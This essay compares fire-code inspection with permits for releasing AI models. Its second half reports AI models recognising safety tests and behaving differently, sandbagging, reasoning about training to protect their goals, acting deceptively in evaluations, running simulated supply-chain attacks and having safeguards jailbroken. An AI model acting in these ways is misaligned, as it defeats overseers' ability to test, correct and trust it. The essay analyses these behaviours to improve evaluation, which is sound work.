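Before the programme, fires fell by 33 percent in the commercial buildings and by 32 percent in the houses. No one inspected the houses, so the fall in commercial fires is weak evidence that inspections prevented fires. After the programme began, fires rose by 5 percent in commercial buildings and by 10 percent in houses. If commercial fires had risen as fast as house fires, there would have been about 305 a year instead of 289. At face value, then, tripling the inspections prevented about 16 commercial fires a year, or 5 percent. But commercial fires had dropped by 76 in a single year before the programme, so a difference of 16 could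 easily be chance.

Portland soon ended the experiment. Business groups objected to the inspection fees, and in July 2000 the fire bureau began inspecting many lower-risk buildings only every second or third year.

### Few other studies count fires

The office of the Illinois state fire marshal made more than 18,000 inspections a year but had never evaluated them. The study from the 1970s was one of the few full-scale studies that Wood (1999) found for *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Fire Prevention Enforcement*. One explanation for the scarcity, which Wood takes from an earlier paper by a fire officer, is that the law requires a city to enforce its code equally, so officials can't leave some buildings uninspected as a control group. Inspections are also hard to evaluate because fire departments can count only the fires that occur, not the ones that inspectors prevent.

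In fiscal year 2012, more than a decade later, fire inspectors in Washington, D.C., made 11,120 visits, but Faust's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Fire Code Inspections in Washington, DC* found that the department also had no data to show whether those visits were effective.

The Lab @ DC, a research team in the same city, later got around the legal obstacle with a different randomised evaluation, which tested whether lists of the riskiest buildings helped inspectors find more violations. To identify those buildings, the team built a statistical model that sorted buildings into eight groups by fire risk, and the top three groups did have far more fires than the rest. Ranking buildings this way is a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors. But the evaluation measured violations rather than fires, and in Portland inspectors found and corrected tens of thousands of violations without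 any clear change in fires.

England may offer a natural experiment, because some of its fire services cut inspections much more than others. These services check whether public buildings and the shared parts of blocks of flats comply with fire safety law. According to the Fire Industry Association's *Fire safety checks hit record low in England* (2020), the number of checks fell by 43 percent between 2010–11 and 2019–20, to 48,400. In Northumberland it fell by 73 percent, from 1,560 to 427. If inspection prevents many fires, then fires in the buildings subject to inspection should have risen more, or fallen less, where the cuts were deepest.

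The comparison would have to account for cuts to fire engines and firefighters, which a service short of money may also have made. The results of the checks can't replace this comparison. The UK government's *Fire prevention and protection statistics, England, April 2023 to March 2024* reports 49,835 checks, of which 58 percent were satisfactory, the lowest share since 2010–11. The share may be low because buildings got worse when inspectors came less often, or because inspectors with less time went to the worst buildings first.

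### Why a long fall in deaths proves little

Fires kill far fewer Americans than they used to. Deaths in home fires fell by 53 percent between 1977–78 and 2013, according to Buildings' *Fires Decrease in 2013*, and home fires account for almost all civilian fire deaths. Most of the improvement therefore came in private homes, which inspectors don't routinely enter. Fewer people smoke, more homes have smoke alarms, and manufacturers make safer heaters and furniture. An official responsible for fire analysis at the NFPA told Portland's auditor that nobody could say with confidence which changes had caused the decline, though smoke alarms seemed to be the most important.

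Comparing places has similar problems. *Seminal research highlights factors that have reduced loss*, from Daily Dispatch, describes an NFPA study that found that states with higher fire death rates tended to have more smokers and more people living in poverty or in rural areas. In Illinois, fire deaths fell by only 2 percent between 1986 and 1995, while the national total fell by almost 28 percent. Wood found that the state's inspectors spent much of their time in places where fires rarely killed anyone, including racetracks, fairgrounds and telephone switching stations, so the smaller drop doesn't mean they were useless.

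Inspection is hard to separate from the other layers of fire safety, even in principle. In NFPA figures for 2017 to 2021, fires in properties with sprinklers killed 90 percent fewer civilians per fire than fires in properties without them. These properties probably differ in other ways, but even if sprinklers cause most of the difference, they don't work when the owner has shut the valve. An inspector who gets the valve reopened helps save lives in a later fire, but the figures don't record that contribution.

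### Four fires that inspection did not prevent

Studying only disasters makes inspection look worse than it is, but it shows how inspection fails. Officials may never visit a building. They may visit and miss the hazard, or notice it and do too little. They may also believe a dangerous product is safe because of a misleading test.

The fire marshal of West Warwick, Rhode Island, had inspected the Station nightclub several times without reporting the foam that its owners had put on the walls to reduce noise. On February 20, 2003, a band's fireworks ignited the foam, and 100 people died. The marshal later told a grand jury that he hadn't noticed the foam because he was concentrating on a door that opened the wrong way. Flammable wall coverings were already a known danger. FireRescue1 lists rules on interior finishes among the changes that followed the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire, which killed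 492 people in 1942.

To investigate the Station fire, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, rebuilt part of the club and set it on fire. The room became deadly in about 90 seconds without sprinklers but stayed survivable with them. The band had no permit for its fireworks, so no official had checked whether fireworks would be safe there. A marshal who recognised the foam could have ordered the owners to remove it.

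The fire department in Oakland, California, had no record of ever inspecting the Ghost Ship, a warehouse where artists lived and held parties without the city's permission. Thirty-six people died in a fire there on December 2, 2016. Investigators never established how the fire started, but the building had no sprinklers, and people upstairs had to escape down a makeshift staircase. Two weeks earlier, a building inspector had gone there to check a complaint about illegal construction, but left when he couldn't get in. The city could have sought a warrant, and once inside, officials could have stopped the parties and ordered the residents out.

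Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, had plenty of official attention before it burned. A refurbishment that ended in 2016 covered it in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the panels, then up and around the building, killing 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, in 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how badly they burned in tests when bent into the box shape used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a large-scale test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, but did not mention them in its marketing.

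The inquiry also blamed the council's building inspectors, who could have refused to approve the cladding but failed to scrutinise the design properly. The fire service was in a weaker position once the work was finished. *Fire prevention and protection statistics, England, April 2025 to March 2026*, from the housing ministry (MHCLG), explains that English fire law covers the shared parts of residential buildings. Lawyers disagreed about whether those parts included the outside walls until Parliament settled the matter in 2021. Where the law applies, officials have strong powers. Guidance from Cumbria Fire and Rescue Service (2023) lists an enforcement notice, which sets a deadline for repairs, and a prohibition notice, which immediately closes or restricts a building if the risk is serious enough.

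### The bar in Crans-Montana

The fourth fire broke out early on New Year's Day 2026 in Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana. That week, *Swiss NYE fire* (Oelofse, 2026) reported that it had killed 40 people and injured 116. Investigators thought sparks had probably ignited synthetic soundproofing on the ceiling.

Regulations in the canton of Valais require municipalities to carry out annual fire inspections of buildings open to the public. Officials inspected the bar in 2016, 2018 and 2019, but not between 2020 and 2025. The mayor said the council had had no indication that the inspections weren't taking place.

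A council that looked only at the total number of inspections in the municipality could have wrongly believed that they were going well. According to PlanetSKI's *Crans-Montana Bar Not Safety Checked for Five Years* (2026), the safety officer made 1,430 fire checks in 2025, but only 113, about 8 percent, were periodic checks of the kind the bar should have had.

The missing visits may not have been the most important failure. Inspectors requested changes after the three earlier inspections but never raised a problem with the soundproofing, Carrier Management (2026) reports. According to To Vima, they found the ceiling acceptable in 2019. If so, they might have approved it again on six more visits of the same kind. After the fire, the municipality hired an outside firm to inspect every public establishment and check the quality of materials, which Swissinfo notes the law did not require.

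The safety checks also had gaps before 2016. Michoud (2026), in *Crans-Montana*, reports that nobody carried out a complete check before the bar opened in 2015, and that the questioning of the municipality's safety officer focused on gaps in the checks, especially in the basement. The owners may have known more than the inspectors did, since an inspector who visits a bar by day sees the ceiling but not the sparklers. Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026) reports messages from 2019 that suggest the owners knew sparklers could set the bar alight.

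The criminal case is still open, so this account may change. Swissinfo's *Prosecutors charge 15th person in fatal Crans-Montana fire* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a former municipal councillor in July, the 15th person to be charged. One of the owners was questioned again in November. But before the fire, officials could have ordered the owners to remove the foam or stop using sparklers. The municipality banned all indoor pyrotechnics within days of the deaths.

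| Fire | How inspection failed | What officials could have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Station nightclub, 2003 | The inspector missed the foam | Removal of the foam, and no fireworks without a permit |
| Ghost Ship, 2016 | The fire department never inspected, and a building inspector did not get in | An end to the parties and to people living there |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Misleading tests hid the danger, and the council's inspectors did not look closely enough | Different cladding, before the builders put it up |
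| Crans-Montana, 2026 | Inspectors missed or accepted the ceiling, then stopped coming | Removal of the foam, and a ban on sparklers |

### Lists, return visits and honest tests

Fire inspectors miss buildings that aren't on their lists. The Kansas City Auditor's Office found that the city's inspectors worked from an incomplete list of addresses and had no effective way to update it, so a place missing one year was likely to be missing the next. The problem is larger in Chicago, where the Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Chicago Fire Department's Annual Fire Prevention Inspections and Tests* (2025) found that only 16.8 percent of the buildings and tenant spaces in the fire department's database had their required annual inspection within a 12-month period. Nearly half of the buildings had gone five years or more without one. The department replied that it was not responsible for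 maintaining an inventory of buildings. The 1970s researchers had already suggested a cheap remedy, which was to assign each inspector an area to check street by street.

An AI regulator would have a much shorter list, though a small developer could still be missing from it.

Finding a fault achieves little if nobody makes the owner fix it. After a Chicago building failed its annual inspection, the median wait for a second visit was 5.2 months, and about one in eight failed inspections never led to one. The Illinois Answers Project describes an investigation that linked failures in the city's inspection and enforcement system to 61 deaths in buildings the city had been warned were unsafe. City officials denied any systemic problem and any responsibility for the deaths. ARI's plan for AI is much stricter, at least on paper. Its fictional developer has seven days to answer a findings letter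 and may not use the model in the meantime.

Inspectors also need enough experience to recognise what they are looking at. During Portland's expansion, the fire bureau had 20 inspector positions. At one point four were vacant and 14 were held by new recruits, leaving only two experienced inspectors. Some inspectors had left because they disliked the hostility from businesses. A new AI testing office that grew quickly would probably also have mostly inexperienced staff, and better-paid jobs at AI companies would tempt the good ones away.

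Grenfell is the most worrying of the four fires for a release permit, because more frequent and diligent fire inspections would not have exposed the false test data. An official who can't burn a wall panel has to trust whoever did, and in Grenfell's case the manufacturers had arranged or concealed the tests. A permit office that relied on developers' own evaluations would be in the same position. ARI proposes that government specialists run their own tests. Developers would then no longer control the results, but it would still be unclear whether a test can find a danger hidden inside a model.

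### How large a trial would have to be

Most large cities have a backlog of inspections, so officials could test whether inspection prevents fires by choosing at random which buildings to inspect this year and which to inspect next year, then counting the fires in both groups. This might satisfy the rule on equal enforcement, because chance would decide the order and every building would get an inspection.

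Such a trial would have to be large. Portland had about 460 fires a year in roughly 32,000 inspectable premises, or 1.4 for every 100 (counting some that started inside flats, where inspectors don't go). If inspection prevents a quarter of fires, the low end of what the 1970s study implies, a one-year trial would need about 15,000 premises in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Together, the groups would include almost every inspectable building in Portland. If inspectors prevent only 8 percent of fires, the most they could achieve by removing visible hazards, each group would need about 160,000 premises, so several big cities would have to take part or one city would have to run the trial for years.

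A cheaper step, which Portland's auditor recommended, would be to record, for every building fire, the date of the last inspection and whether an inspector could have prevented the fire. Good departments inspect dangerous buildings more often, so these records alone could misleadingly link frequent inspection to more fires. Comparing English fire services before and after their cuts would partly avoid this problem. The pandemic, when Chicago suspended some inspections, is a worse test because so many workplaces stood empty.

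None of these methods would show how often inspection prevents a disaster on the scale of the Station or Crans-Montana, because such fires are too rare to yield reliable statistics. In *Pilot Demonstration of an Impact Evaluation Protocol*, published 11 years after the Station fire, Hall and Karter (2014) were still working out how to measure the effect of the investigation's recommendations, starting with whether the model codes had changed. A more direct test would be to send inspectors into buildings with known faults, such as flammable foam on a ceiling, and count how many inspectors report the faults.

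## Can an inspection reveal what is dangerous in an AI model?

A fire inspector who finds a locked exit knows that people could die behind it in a fire and that unlocking it would let them out. Nobody can inspect an AI model this way. An expert who read all its parameters would not find the ones that let it break into a computer network, so testers have to run the model and watch what it does.

The main objection to treating a release permit like a fire permit is that an inspection may not reveal what is dangerous in a model. A fire official works from a code that lists the known ways a building can kill people. But there is no accepted theory of which tests a model must pass before officials can call it safe, so a clean result means only that one group of testers, using one set of tests, found nothing dangerous.

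A test can miss a danger for several unrelated reasons. The testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability. A dangerous failure may be too rare to show up during testing. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The harm may also depend on something outside the model, such as a particular user or other software. More testing helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

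### A test that found the danger

Some tests reveal dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a well-defended company. AISI's earlier ranges had a planted weakness for models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one has no planted route in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

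OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive wrote that his team had expected the range to hold for much longer.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no human defenders opposed them, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The results therefore don't show what a customer could do with the public version. They are still strong evidence of ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of winning 12 times in a row.

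When testers get a model to display a dangerous ability, they show that it has the ability, at least under the test's conditions. Failing to do so shows much less, because another team might succeed with the same model. But a permit office would rely mostly on such failures, since it would approve the models in which it had found nothing.

### Getting the most out of a model

First, an inspection can fail at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model does better with good scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and divide a long task into steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared models with a basic scaffold to models with the best one available. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 percent. The newest model with a basic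 scaffold usually did worse than the previous generation with the best one.

A tester with poor tools could therefore underestimate a model by a generation. The gap had narrowed in AISI's latest tests, though the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less important or the test had become too easy. It also acknowledged that its results may generally understate what models can do.

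Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how much text it can process in each. Before Zero Energy, AISI used a simulated attack of 32 steps called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a single attempt would have failed 70 percent of the time, and three attempts would all have failed about a third of the time. AISI let the strongest models process up to 100 million tokens, or small pieces of text, in each attempt, while many runs with older models stopped at 10 million. A permit would need rules on the number of attempts and the token limit, just as a furnace test needs a rule on how long the fire burns.

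Even skilled testers can get different results for the same model. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest group, called Elite. Yet GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest test in every completed run. Both results can be right, because the tasks differ, but an official deciding on a permit would still need a reason to give one of them more weight.

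OpenAI's partial answer is to change who bears the burden of proof. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level, and expanded its testing of safeguards and security to match. AISI's later results supported the rating.

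A permit office could adopt the same rule and treat a model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. That would protect the public against modest errors in elicitation, but it would delay some harmless models. It wouldn't help much against a large error, because OpenAI applied the rule only after seeing strong results, and if testers elicit so little of a model's ability that it looks weak, nobody will think there is a danger to rule out.

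### Abilities that outgrow the tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has run into a related difficulty with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Measuring it requires tasks that are hard enough for the model and good estimates of how long people take to do them.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The larger collection made the results less uncertain, but they are still too uncertain to support a precise legal limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake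 had lowered some recent models' results by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. Choices in the analysis affect the results more when models solve nearly all the tasks in a collection.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses those 228 tasks using results from 26 models, and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both time horizons grew tenfold. A law that required a permit above some time horizon would have to account for this unevenness.

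By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If a testing office wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two skilled people attempt every one, the attempts would take 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks for one person, before anyone tested a model.

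Inspectors can't yet rely on AI to write their tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can check the answer to a coding problem, but they help much less in judging whether a model chose a promising research direction. This matters for a permit because ARI wants officials to watch for automated AI research, which depends on that kind of judgement.

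Tests can also overstate ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates built on METR's scale with company data about real work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. The comparison is rough, because daily company work is much messier than a benchmark. But an office that relied on benchmarks alone might hold back a model that couldn't do much damage outside them.

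### Failures too rare to see

A dangerous ability is a concern even if the model shows it only sometimes, because an attacker can keep trying. A harmful tendency is something the model does without being asked, and its frequency matters a great deal.

Frequent misbehaviour is fairly easy to catch. GPT-6 Astra attacked the open-source software supply chain in 29.2 percent of AISI's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The model created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated projects, without touching any real ones. At that rate, testers running ten simulations would have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one attack.

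For rare failures, the arithmetic is much less kind. Here is an illustrative example. Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean result at 95 percent confidence:

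(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

The model could therefore still fail as often as about 3 times in every 10,000 uses. If customers used it 10 million times a day, it could fail as many as 3,000 times a day. To lower that maximum rate to one failure in a million uses, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Testers can afford to ask a short question that many times, but not to repeat a long task that often. AISI did 12 runs. If every run were like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million and take 154,000 hours of running time, though testers could do many at once.

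The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of real use, which is hard to ensure. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in one test the model acted deceptively 3.4 percent of the time when the instructions stated its goal mildly and 21 percent when they stated it forcefully. A tester who used only the mild wording could have run a million trials and measured the 3.4 percent very precisely without learning how the model would treat a more demanding user.

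### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It limits an inspection more than the rarity of a dangerous behaviour does, because inspectors can't overcome it by running more trials of the same kind. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a million trials without dangerous behaviour show only how it behaves in tests.

Models often consider whether they are being tested. In 48 percent of samples from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, the model reasoned about how the environment would grade it. That figure alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed, but OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes evidence from Apollo's work that covert misbehaviour became more common when models reasoned less about evaluation.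 According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, a training method significantly reduced covert behaviour, but part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

Models seem to differ widely in how often they recognise a safety test and adjust their responses. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes tests by Neo Research, which put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. If they are right, this behaviour will probably become more common as models improve, and it will be most common in the frontier models that a permit is meant to cover.

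A club owner can similarly hide a hazard by clearing the aisles on the morning of an announced inspection, and the fire department can respond by coming on a different day. A surprise visit doesn't work on a model that recognises a test from its contents, so the testers have to make the whole situation convincing. A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something there that it wouldn't do in a situation it took to be real.

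Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test of ability, would be worse still, because the model would look weak as well as harmless. AISI's trends report, whose evidence runs only to 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, but it had no evidence of any model attempting it spontaneously.

A newer finding makes the worry harder to dismiss. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Zhipu's model occasionally reasons about how its present actions will affect later training. They noticed this reasoning in transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training, and they had not tried to produce it. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training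 was over.

This case shows why a pass mark isn't enough. The two researchers found the pattern by reading what the model wrote before answering, and a table of scores would not have shown it. The reasoning appeared only occasionally, and the model was not deceiving its inspectors.

### Harm that depends on users, tools and other systems

Some dangers depend partly on who uses the model. Laboratory instructions are harmless if the person who has them can't follow them. To find out whether a model makes a dangerous person more capable, researchers have to test people as well as the model.

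AISI has done this for the early steps of some biological work. It asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a protocol is only part of the work, so the study doesn't show how many of these people could have made anything dangerous. But it does measure how much the models helped people with that step, which quizzing the models alone would not.

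How well safeguards work also depends on who is attacking them. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some had improved greatly. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. Other developers have put far less work into safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so it would be worth having the safeguard tests repeated independently.

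Other software can also change the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of two models that are more dangerous together than apart. An office that tested them one by one would miss the added danger. It could test common combinations, but not every program that a customer might later connect to a model.

Testing has its own risks. OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached during cyber evaluations on July 19, 2026, according to a company report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). A realistic test of hacking ability needs containment strong enough to hold the model, and a permit office would have to build that first.

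### How much a pass would be worth

All four problems lower the share of dangerous models that an inspection catches. To see how much this share matters, suppose officials test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and the test wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones. The table compares a fairly good test with a poor one.

| | The test catches 60% of dangerous models | The test catches 10% of dangerous models |
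|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 | 90 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Share of passed models that are dangerous | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Safe models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Share of failed models that are dangerous | 57% | 18% |

Under the poor test, a model with a permit has a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent for an untested model, so the public learns almost nothing from a permit. More than four in five of the models that fail would be safe, so developers would have good reason to complain. The fairly good test cuts the danger by more than half. For fewer than 1 percent of permitted models to be dangerous, the test would have to catch about 92 of the 100 dangerous ones.

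Running two tests can help, provided they fail for different reasons. If each independently catches 60 percent of the dangerous models, only 16 of the 100 dangerous models pass both, and about 1.9 percent of the passed models are dangerous. But if the same 40 models recognise both tests, the second catches none of them and only adds false alarms. An office that spent its whole budget on similar tests could easily overestimate how safe it was.

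Nobody knows the real numbers, and the true share of dangerous models could be much lower than 10 percent. "Dangerous" can also mean anything from a model that helps with minor fraud to one that could help cause a pandemic. Whether 4.5 percent is acceptable depends mostly on which kinds of dangerous model the test missed.

### Laboratories find hidden fire hazards

Supporters of inspection can reply that fire hazards are often invisible too, so fire officials rely on laboratories that burn wall panels to test them. On this view, testing a model is no more unusual than testing a panel, and AI just needs its own laboratories.

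This is a good reply when a laboratory can reproduce the danger. Zero Energy is the AI equivalent of a fire test on a full-sized wall. AISI built something close to a real company network, ran the attack, and could check with little room for dispute whether the model got in. Adding active defenders and correct initial access would make the next version more realistic. The same method should work for other abilities with clear results.

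The reply is weaker for a model's tendencies. A panel burns the same way in or out of a laboratory, and its makers know which conditions matter, such as heat, air and mounting. Researchers have no comparable list for a model's behaviour. If a change of wording can raise the rate of deception sixfold, something nobody has thought of could matter just as much. A misleading laboratory test can also be worse than none, because people rely on it, as they did with the tests of Grenfell's cladding.

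### What examiners can inspect besides the model

Examiners can also look at the company. A fire official checks records of sprinkler tests as well as the sprinklers, and much of an AI developer's work leaves records. The table lists what a permit office could learn from each kind of evidence and the limits of that evidence.

| What examiners inspect | What they could find | What they could still miss |
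|---|---|---|
| Records of the developer's tests | Weak elicitation, abandoned tests and bad results that it left out | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| The model's written reasoning | Cheating, sandbagging and recognition of tests | Anything the model does not write down |
| The training run | When a worrying tendency first appeared | Whether it will lead to harm after release |
| Safeguards | How much effort it takes to get round them | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
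| Security | Whether a thief could copy the parameters | What the model would do for the thief |

METR tried two of these checks before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

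The checklist depends on the developer telling the truth. A government could strengthen it by revoking permits obtained with false statements, as the model fire code allows. A review of the reasoning works well only if the AI model writes down what matters, as GLM-5.3 did when it openly stated its thoughts about training.

A later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went further into a company and examined how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when evidence had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it.

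The redactions limited what the public could check, but METR still saw the evidence. Redactions are less of a problem for a permit office, because government examiners can read trade secrets without publishing them. The harder problem is that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what it meant. An examiner with the legal power to enter the building could get the documents and still not know how to interpret them.

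Training is probably the best place to extend inspection, for the same reason that officials check building work before a wall covers it. Højmark and Newman similarly argue for studying models throughout training instead of testing only the finished version. A model that has learned to protect its goals may show no sign of it by the end of training, but earlier records might show its reasoning as it developed. ARI's resident examiners could ask for those records, though not from a foreign developer that simply published its parameters.

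Checking safeguards and security is the most practical option in the near term. Testers don't need a theory of why a model is dangerous to find out whether simple attacks defeat its protections. By Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 would have failed such a check. A permit based only on these checks would still help guard against theft and misuse by customers, but it would do little about a model that caused harm while carrying out an ordinary customer's request.

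### Looking inside the model

The most ambitious approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. If researchers could identify the internal signs of deception or of a dangerous skill, inspectors could rely less on the model's behaviour. They might even be able to tell when a model had recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic has altered the internal activity of models to make them less aware of tests and then watched for changes in behaviour. This method is promising but not yet reliable enough to base a permit on. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that an AISI team repeated such experiments on GLM-5, an open-weight model, and found that alterations unrelated to test awareness changed the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario just as much as the intended ones did.

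If a model behaves worse after researchers suppress its awareness of a test, they can't assume that the suppression was the reason, because almost any disturbance to the model might have had the same effect. Better methods are still possible, and researchers would find them by comparing the intended alteration with unrelated ones. For now, an inspector can use interpretability to find extra leads, but not to certify that a model is safe.

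### Measuring the inspectors

Testing the inspectors could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could train some models to have known dangerous abilities or tendencies, mix them with ordinary models, and give them all to an inspection team that doesn't know which are which. Fire inspectors could be tested the same way, by sending them into buildings with flammable foam on the ceiling. The share of hidden dangers the team finds would replace the invented 60 percent in the example above, and the share of ordinary models it rejects would replace the 5 percent.

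If the team examined 50 altered models and caught 30, its true catch rate would probably be between 46 and 72 percent. Even that wide range would distinguish a useful inspection from a nearly useless one. The trial's main weakness is that dangers researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A fair trial would therefore include models that recognise when they are being tested about as often as current frontier models do.

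Nobody knows what faults a real model has, but two teams could inspect it separately and compare their findings. Suppose each team finds 20 serious faults, and 10 of them are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 40. Together the teams have found 30, leaving about 10 that both missed. If the teams share tools and assumptions, they will tend to find and miss the same faults, and the true number left will be higher than this estimate.

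If a team caught nine in ten planted dangers, including in models that readily recognise tests, that would answer most of the objection to inspection for the kinds of danger the team had practised on. If good teams with full access caught only one in ten, officials would do better to spend the money on checking safeguards and security, and they could no longer claim in a release permit that the model itself was safe.

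## Who may order a halt, on what grounds and with what appeal

Inspectors will miss some dangerous models, so a government may want to stop one that people already use. A halt power is the legal authority to block, suspend or withdraw a model. In June 2026 the United States had no law creating such a power specifically for AI. The government used export controls instead, and Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

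### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

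On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, or way past the safeguards, for Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that they did not describe. The models were still up when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

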